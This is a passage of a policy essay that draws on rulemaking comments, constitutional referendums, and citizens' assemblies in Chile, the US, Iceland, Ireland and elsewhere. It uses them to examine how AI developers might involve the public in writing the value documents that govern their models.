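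Expert help also seems to matter. In *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, Judge-Lord examined 182 rulemakings and found that tribal governments and groups from communities directly affected by pollution were among the least likely to get the changes they wanted. Substantive change was more likely when public interest law organisations raised the same kind of concern. This could be because lawyers can turn a grievance into a specific demand that an agency has to answer, or because they choose cases they can win. People worried about a value document may similarly need someone who can tell them which clause to challenge and what to propose instead.

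Public pressure can have broader effects too. In an early draft of a paper on climate policy, Judge-Lord concludes that pressure to recognise claims about science and fairness systematically affects policymaking. The work on environmental justice also found that activists changed how agencies discussed policy, even under administrations hostile to their cause. Changing how an agency explains a rule is a weaker effect than changing what the rule requires. The distinction is less clear in a value document, because a developer may also use the explanations in training.

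A campaign can also appear to fail because staff dealt with the most obvious objections before publication and had already decided not to concede the remaining points. Officials probably knew that the 21 EPA proposals that attracted about 1,000 campaigns would be controversial, so the lack of later changes doesn't prove that public pressure had no effect on the proposals.

### Comments written and sorted by AI

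AI could make it much easier for ordinary people to write a specific, well-argued comment. Spangher and colleagues used models to generate comments on proposals from 558 rulemakings. The generated comments sounded much like real ones but made different points. Only 18% to 30% of the claims generated without a special prompt matched a claim a person had made about the same proposal.

The model-written comments were also milder. Only 5.1% of the claims from GPT-5 mini opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30.4% of people's claims. About 86% of its claims recommended modifying the proposal, compared with 44% of people's. Arguments from personal experience fell from 5.8% to 0.8%. Where a model and a real commenter addressed the same point, most models agreed most often with government bodies or industry and least often with labour unions. Asking the models to write as particular kinds of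 commenter did little to fix this.

Newer models may do better, and a person who tells a model exactly what to argue will get a different result from someone who asks it for ideas. But at least seven federal agencies already report using AI to help analyse comments, so models could soften objections both when helping people write comments and when summarising them for officials. In a consultation on a value document, the developer's own model might do both. Publishing every comment in full would let outsiders check the summaries, but not recover objections that people dropped because of a model's response.

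## What happened when drafts written by a few went to citizens' panels and public votes?

National constitutions are the longest record of what happens when a few people write a founding text and a wider body reviews it. They also let us study the power to reject a draft separately from the power to change it. Chilean voters could reject a constitution but not edit it. In Iceland, the public's suggestions made it into a draft, but the public couldn't make parliament adopt it.

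### How often do voters say no?

*The constitutional referendum in historical perspective*, by Elkins and Hudson, gathers results for nearly every national vote on a constitution between 1789 and 2016. Voters approved 168 of 179 new constitutions (94%), but only 277 of 451 amendments (61%).

The 94% figure could mean that voters will accept almost anything. A full constitution may run to 20,000 words and cover dozens of subjects, so many people have no real opinion of it as a whole. Elkins and Hudson suspect that people without an opinion tend to vote yes. An amendment is often a single paragraph on one subject, so voters can understand it well enough to oppose it.

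But drafters who fear rejection and make concessions before the vote would rarely lose too, as in the setter model. Leaders can also avoid votes they expect to lose. Elkins and Hudson found 68 new constitutions that replaced one requiring referendums on amendments, so people might have expected a vote on the new constitution. Leaders held a vote in only half of these cases.

The 11 failures support both explanations. In five cases, leaders had little or no choice about holding the vote. In four others, including Zimbabwe in 2000, a president or regime seeking more power called an optional vote and misjudged the public. Many of the successes also came from undemocratic countries, where official counts are less trustworthy. Elkins and Hudson estimate that an amendment's chance of passing falls by 40% when a country scores one standard deviation higher on a common measure of democracy.

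In Australia, approval has depended heavily on the question. *Getting to Yes* (Kildea, 2025) found that Australians have passed 75% of state constitutional referendums but only 18% of national ones, whose failures include the 1999 vote on a republic. Politicians chose the state questions carefully. The proposals were mostly uncontroversial changes to institutions that the main parties supported, and voters who had heard little about them followed their party's advice. The approval rate in American states was similar to that in Australian states, with voters passing 70 of 99 constitutional amendments in 2022, according to Ballotpedia's *Voters approve of 71% of the 99 statewide constitutional amendments*.

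Elkins and Hudson conclude that leaders who want to win should propose a whole new text, while citizens who want an effective veto are better off voting on separate changes at long intervals. Bell and colleagues' experiment seems to support votes on whole documents, but its participants compared two complete value documents, whereas referendum voters usually choose between one new document and a status quo they may be tired of. A developer that put a full rewrite to a yes-or-no vote would therefore have a good chance of winning, but the win would be weak evidence that the drafters had served the public.

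### Chile's two rejected drafts

In October 2020, about 78% of Chilean voters chose to replace the constitution that Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship had written in 1980. A mainly left-wing convention wrote the first draft. According to DW, the draft included a right to abortion, stronger Indigenous rights, and a rule that women hold at least half the positions in public institutions. In September 2022, 62% of voters rejected it.

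A council with a right-wing majority then produced a draft that protected life from conception and allowed faster deportation of undocumented migrants. In December 2023, 56% of voters rejected this draft too. Chile became the first country to reject two constitutional proposals in a row, as Americas Quarterly's *REACTION* noted. Both votes were binding. Voting was compulsory, so a small group of committed opponents can't explain the results.

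The two rejections are strong evidence that a public vote can stop drafters who go too far in either direction. They also show that the threat of rejection doesn't always restrain drafters. The second council had seen voters reject the first draft, yet it still proposed more than they would accept. In 2023, a commission of 24 experts chosen by Congress had agreed on a more moderate starting text. The council was elected but still out of step with voters, and its majority amended that text before it reached the public.

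Both the text and voters' distrust of the drafters seem to have mattered. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Chileans rejected a second attempt to change their constitution* gives two main reasons for the 2022 rejection, which were how the convention's members had worked (31%) and the fear that the draft would divide Chileans too much (26%). Such distrust is a useful defence when the drafters' leanings are public. Chileans knew which parties and movements their drafters came from, but users of an AI model might not know that somebody had won over the people writing its value document.

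After the second vote, President Gabriel Boric ruled out a third attempt, and the 1980 constitution stayed in force. Politicians had amended it more than 70 times by then, so it was no longer Pinochet's text, but nearly four-fifths of voters had asked for a new constitution and did not get one. Either draft's failure would have pleased anyone who wanted to keep the old text.

Rejection can lead to a better draft if the drafters have to try again. In May 1946, French voters rejected a constitution with a single-chamber parliament. Two left-wing parties had written it, and parties of the centre and right opposed it. In October, voters approved a revised version with a second chamber. France had to try again because its voters had decided in 1945 to replace their pre-war constitution and to require a referendum on the new one. Chile's politicians could stop drafting because the country still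 had a working constitution.

### How American ratifiers won a Bill of Rights

On 12 September 1787, days before the Philadelphia convention finished its work on the US Constitution, Elbridge Gerry and George Mason asked for a committee to prepare a bill of rights. Every state delegation that voted rejected the proposal. The finished text went to elected state conventions, which could accept or reject it but not amend it. It needed the approval of nine states to take effect.

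Many delegates to these conventions wanted amendments before ratifying. In Massachusetts, where supporters of the Constitution feared defeat, they offered a compromise in which the convention would ratify the text as it stood and recommend amendments for the new Congress to consider. The Constitution passed there by 187 votes to 168 in February 1788. Four of the five states that ratified later that year also recommended amendments, including Virginia, which voted 89 to 79, and New York, which voted 30 to 27. North Carolina refused to ratify until late 1789, after Congress had proposed a set of amendments.

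The deal did not legally bind Congress. James Madison, one of the main drafters, had thought a bill of rights unnecessary, but he promised to support one under pressure while running for Congress against James Monroe. He introduced his proposals in June 1789. Congress sent twelve amendments to the states, and by December 1791 enough states had ratified the ten that became the Bill of Rights.

So people who could only say yes or no got a major addition that the drafters had refused. But Madison, one of those drafters, wrote the first version of it. He drew heavily on the states' recommendations about individual rights and mostly left out those that would have weakened the new government. Several states had asked for limits on Congress's power to impose direct taxes, for instance, but Congress proposed none.

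The ratifiers had advantages that a single mass electorate would lack. The states voted one after another, so the Constitution's supporters could notice opposition and make an offer before the remaining states voted. The delegates met in person and could bargain as a group, and the elections that followed let voters hold politicians to their promises. A developer could copy part of this by putting a value document to several regional panels in turn and publishing its response to each before the next one voted. It would also need a rule making its promises enforceable.

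### Whose suggestions reached the text?

Voters in Chile and delegates in America received a finished draft. In other countries, people could send in suggestions during drafting, and the political scientist Alexander Hudson has traced what happened to those suggestions.

Iceland gave the public its best chance to shape a draft. After the country's banks collapsed in 2008, protests brought down the government, and the next one began work on a new constitution. Voters chose 25 people from 522 candidates to write it. When the Supreme Court annulled the election because of flaws in the ballots and voting booths, parliament appointed the winners, with one replacement, to a Constitutional Council. Political parties stayed out of the drafting. From April to July 2011, the council published successive drafts online and invited proposals.

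Hudson (2017), in *Does Public Participation Really Matter?*, compared 311 proposals from Icelanders with the changes between drafts. He found 29 cases (9.3%) in which a specific demand or complaint was followed by a matching change. The council never copied a proposer's exact words, but some of the links are convincing. On 21 June a woman wrote that free access to information was important and cited a United Nations report that described internet access as a human right. Three days later the council added a right to internet access. Another Icelander then suggested that it be uncensored, and the draft of 12 July called it "unrestricted".

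The council might have made some of these changes without the proposals. Hudson showed his list to several members, who thought it a reasonable account, although they had an interest in appearing responsive. He also points out that his method misses any influence on which subjects the council discussed. The participants weren't typical Icelanders. Only 204 people, about three-quarters of them men, sent in the 311 proposals, and nine men wrote almost a quarter of the proposals.

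Public proposals affected the chapter on rights more than the design of institutions. Hudson expected this, because drafters can add a right without upsetting the balance of the rest of the text. If the same applies to documents that set an AI's values, the public may be able to add protections for users but have much less effect on the rules about whose instructions take priority.

South Africa ran a much larger programme when it wrote its constitution after apartheid. Cyril Ramaphosa, who chaired the Constitutional Assembly, said that more than two million people took part, and in a survey, 48% of South Africans said they felt they had been part of the process. But *Does Popular Participation in Constitution-Making Matter?* (Hudson, 2020) found that the public's contributions barely changed the text. One drafter told Hudson that the assembly took organised groups far more seriously than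 "random comments by random individuals", and that the programme's real purpose was to make the constitution legitimate. Another said he cared more about the quality of an argument than about how many people made it.

The Constitutional Assembly gave a more favourable account in one document, calling the submissions invaluable and saying that several parties had changed their positions. The assembly was defending its own programme against a critic, but its claim could be true. A party might change its mind after reading hundreds of letters without leaving evidence that a researcher could match to any one of them.

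Brazil falls between the two. Its Constituent Assembly received 72,719 suggestions from the public and also allowed "popular amendments", which needed 30,000 signatures and the support of three organisations. *Marked by popular participation, Brazilian Constitution turns 35* (Rodrigues, 2023) reports that people submitted 122 of these amendments, 83 met the requirements, and 19 became part of the 1988 constitution. One gave organised citizens the right to propose bills to the lower house of Congress. *Making the "Citizen Constitution"* (2022) calls the amendments an extraordinary experiment and argues that they complicate the usual view of Brazil's return to democracy as a conservative one. About a quarter of the valid amendments succeeded, well above the rate for individual suggestions in Iceland, but the comparison is loose because each amendment needed 30,000 signatures and the Icelandic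 suggestions were posts on a website.

Hudson attributes the differences between the countries to the strength of their political parties. A strong party is disciplined and has already decided what it wants, so its drafters have little use for suggestions. Weak parties have more need for public approval and for information about what people want. South Africa had strong parties, and the public had almost no influence on the text. Brazil had weak parties, and the public had some influence. Iceland's drafters had no parties, and the public had the most influence there. Three countries are too few to settle the matter, especially since Iceland had only about 235,000 registered voters.

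An AI company resembles a strong political party. It has a hierarchy, a product plan and views on safety formed before it asked anyone else. Hudson's reasoning implies that the public would have little effect on the company's text, as happened with OpenAI's survey. A captured drafter inside the company would also have no particular need to listen to outsiders.

Iceland's drafters, by contrast, had nobody in power to defend their work. The public had influenced the draft, and in an advisory referendum in October 2012, 66.9% of voters supported it, with turnout of about half. Adopting the constitution required one vote by the sitting parliament and another after the next election. Parliament never held the first vote, and in April 2013 the parties that had governed before the crash returned to power.

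The Icelandic ballot asked whether people supported the draft and then asked five questions about contested issues, so people could support the whole text while disagreeing with part of it. For example, the draft had left the future of the national church to parliament, but a majority said that the constitution should provide for a national church. A ballot like this would suit a value document.

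### What drafters gain from asking

*Elite Fractures, Public Capture* (2025) finds that 40.3% of the constitutions adopted between 1974 and 2021 followed some form of public consultation. Drafters have reasons to consult people even if they don't plan to change anything. Hudson argues in *The impact of public participation in constitution making* that most participants can't tell whether their contributions had any effect, so a consultation can increase support for a text that it did not alter.

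For *Constitutional Cherry-Picking*, Martin searched more than two million words of transcripts from Chile's first convention, along with transcripts from Cuba's National Assembly in December 2018, to see how drafters used public input in their debates. He found that drafters in both countries cited the contributions that supported their plans and passed over the rest. Political newcomers in Chile used public input to justify a break with the old constitution, while Cuba's ruling party used it to present its text as the national consensus.

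This suggests that a captured drafter could also present a change they already wanted as a response to the public, since thousands of comments on a value document will nearly always include a few asking for it. Having somebody other than the drafters summarise the comments would make this harder.

Some evidence suggests that public feedback can influence a draft. Hudson describes a study by Tofigh Maboudi and Ghazal Nadi of Egypt's 2012 constitution, which drafters posted online for people to like or dislike article by article. Articles with more dislikes were more likely to change in later drafts. Martin cites survey experiments in six countries in which participation alone was not enough to win people over, and their view of a constitution depended on whether the process seemed fair and open.

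### Ireland rewrites its citizens' proposal

A citizens' assembly avoids some of these problems because its members study a subject together and vote on joint recommendations. Ireland has used them more successfully than almost any other country. Its Constitutional Convention, which mixed citizens with politicians, voted 79% in favour of same-sex marriage in 2013, and 62% of voters later approved it in a referendum. A later assembly voted 64% in favour of abortion without restriction, and 66% of voters then approved the constitutional change that made a new law possible.

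The Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality, which met in 2020 and 2021, had less success. It wanted to remove a clause from 1937 about the support that a woman gives the state "by her life within the home". Glennon (2024), in *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland*, describes how the proposed replacement changed on its way to the ballot:

| Who proposed it | What the state would have to do | Which care it would cover |
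|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | Take reasonable measures to support care | Care in the home and the wider community |
| Parliamentary committee | Take reasonable measures to support care | Care inside and outside the home and family |
| Government | "Strive to support" care | Care within families |

The weakest version came from the government. A group of 32 people, including the attorney general and senior political advisers, met 16 times between March and November 2023 to agree on the wording. The Irish Times' *Official records show costs row over care referendum wording* (2024) reports that several departments challenged the proposal on care. They may have had good reasons, since a firm duty could have led to expensive court cases. But the minutes came out in April 2024, after the vote, with large parts blacked out.

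Members of Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas, could amend the government's wording. During the debate in January 2024, the Labour Party proposed restoring the committee's wording (Oireachtas, 2024), but it lacked the votes, and the government's version went to voters.

On 8 March 2024, 73.9% of voters rejected the care amendment, and 67.7% rejected a second amendment, which would have extended the constitution's protection of the family to "other durable relationships" besides marriage. Bürgerrat's *"No" in referendums on gender equality* reports that turnout was 44.4%. The 1937 clause stayed, although the assembly, the committee and the government had all wanted to remove it.

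The evidence doesn't show that voters punished the government for diluting the proposal, since the family amendment stayed closer to the assembly's recommendation and also lost. Glennon thinks it may be impossible to identify a single cause. She points out that the government never explained how either amendment would work in practice, such as what extra support carers would receive, whereas before the abortion referendum it had published the law it intended to pass.

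An AI developer could easily do what Ireland's government did. It might ask a citizens' panel what its model should do when a user seems to be in danger, accept the recommendation, and let staff turn it into text. If the panel said the model "must" give emergency contacts and staff wrote that it should "aim to", few people would spot the change, but training might produce a noticeably different model. To prevent this, the panel would need to approve the final wording, or at least publish its own version next to the developer's before any vote.

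### Panels that advise voters

Oregon uses citizens' panels later, once a measure's text is final. In its Citizens' Initiative Review, about two dozen voters spend several days studying a measure on the ballot. They question its supporters and opponents and write a one-page statement, which the state includes in the pamphlet it sends to voters. *Empowering citizen deliberation in direct democratic elections* (Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues) explains that the state tested the review in 2010 and then made it law, partly because voters often don't trust experts and politicians to inform them.

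The panels' statements seem to influence the people who read them. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* (2018) describes an online experiment in which reading a statement changed what Oregon voters knew about the measure, how they weighed competing values and how they planned to vote. A phone survey also found a link between using the statement and voting choices, but some of its results were mixed, and people who seek out a statement may already differ from those who don't. The panels don't control the outcome. In 2010, 21 of 24 panellists opposed longer sentences for certain repeat offenders, but voters passed the measure.

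Gastil (2014), in *Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues*, argues that such statements give busy voters something better to follow than their party. That could be especially useful for a value document, because no party has a familiar position on most of its clauses. A panel could also tell voters what the ballot summary leaves out, such as a weakened safeguard or an option that the developer refused to offer.

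But the panel is also a small group, and so a possible target. Choosing its members by lottery shortly before they meet leaves little time to influence them. The people who choose the question, the witnesses and the reading material are easier to influence. Jane Suiter, one of the designers of Ireland's assemblies, told Democracy Technologies in 2023 that she worried about who set the agenda when AI companies consulted the public. She wanted an independent body to choose the questions, and more openness about who had decided to hold the consultation and when.

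Some developers have given outside organisations control over parts of their public input processes. Saffron Huang said that the Collective Intelligence Project had kept editorial control of Anthropic's 2023 experiment. Meta had outside organisations run its public forum and had to agree in advance to let them publish the results. These arrangements protect a process from interference once it has begun, but the company still decides whether to hold one and what to do afterwards.

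The scope of the question also matters. Ireland's assembly on abortion considered one specific topic and produced a detailed plan. The assembly on gender equality made 45 recommendations on subjects from domestic violence to women in politics, which left the government more room to pick some and interpret others. A developer that asked a panel to discuss "the values of AI" would have even more room.

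Briefing material may matter just as much. Iceland's council began with a 700-page collection from a committee of seven experts, including two complete draft constitutions, and one member called it their main source of information. But Hudson cites a study by Hélène Landemore that found the council's text on religious rights was slightly more liberal than the experts' versions. This is one subject in one country, but it shows that a group can move away from the drafts it starts with.

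Funding is another possible weakness. The Scholars Strategy Network notes that Oregon's reviews rely on private money, while a bill in Massachusetts would have paid for reviews there from the state budget. A developer shouldn't pay directly for a panel that reviews its document, because the organisers would have a reason to please the developer.

### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

The reasons for high pass rates should also apply to votes held by AI developers. A value document, like a constitution, is long and covers many subjects, and if the vote is optional, the developer can choose when to hold it.

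The clearest difference is that a value document has no natural electorate. Chile has a register of voters, but an AI model may have users in almost every country and also affects people who never use it. Whoever decides who can vote has a lot of influence over the result. On the earlier scale from 0 to 10, with a reversion of 1, if the chosen electorate's median voter is at 5 instead of 4, the most permissive draft that can pass moves from 7 to 9. A captured drafter could get everything they wanted by limiting the vote to paying customers.

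Developers also revise these documents far more often than countries revise constitutions. Elkins and Hudson recommend votes at long intervals, but OpenAI changed its Model Spec more than once in 2025 and rewrote it in 2026. Turnout was already low in Ireland and Iceland, and it might fall further if people had to vote on AI every few months. Regular voting hasn't made the Swiss approve everything, though. Switzerland has held 51 constitutional referendums, and the typical amendment wins only 48.8% of the vote. But Switzerland has parties, newspapers and campaign groups that are used to explaining each vote.

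Finally, a private company owns the document. The Electoral Commission's *Report on the Referendums on Family and Care* (2024) explains that Irish governments can't change the constitution without a referendum. Courts can enforce that rule. Uruguay's military government lost a 1980 referendum on a new constitution but put some of the rejected changes into effect anyway. A developer that promised to obey a vote could also change its mind later unless a law or contract prevented it. Users could switch to a competitor more easily than citizens can leave a country, but they would have to notice the change first.
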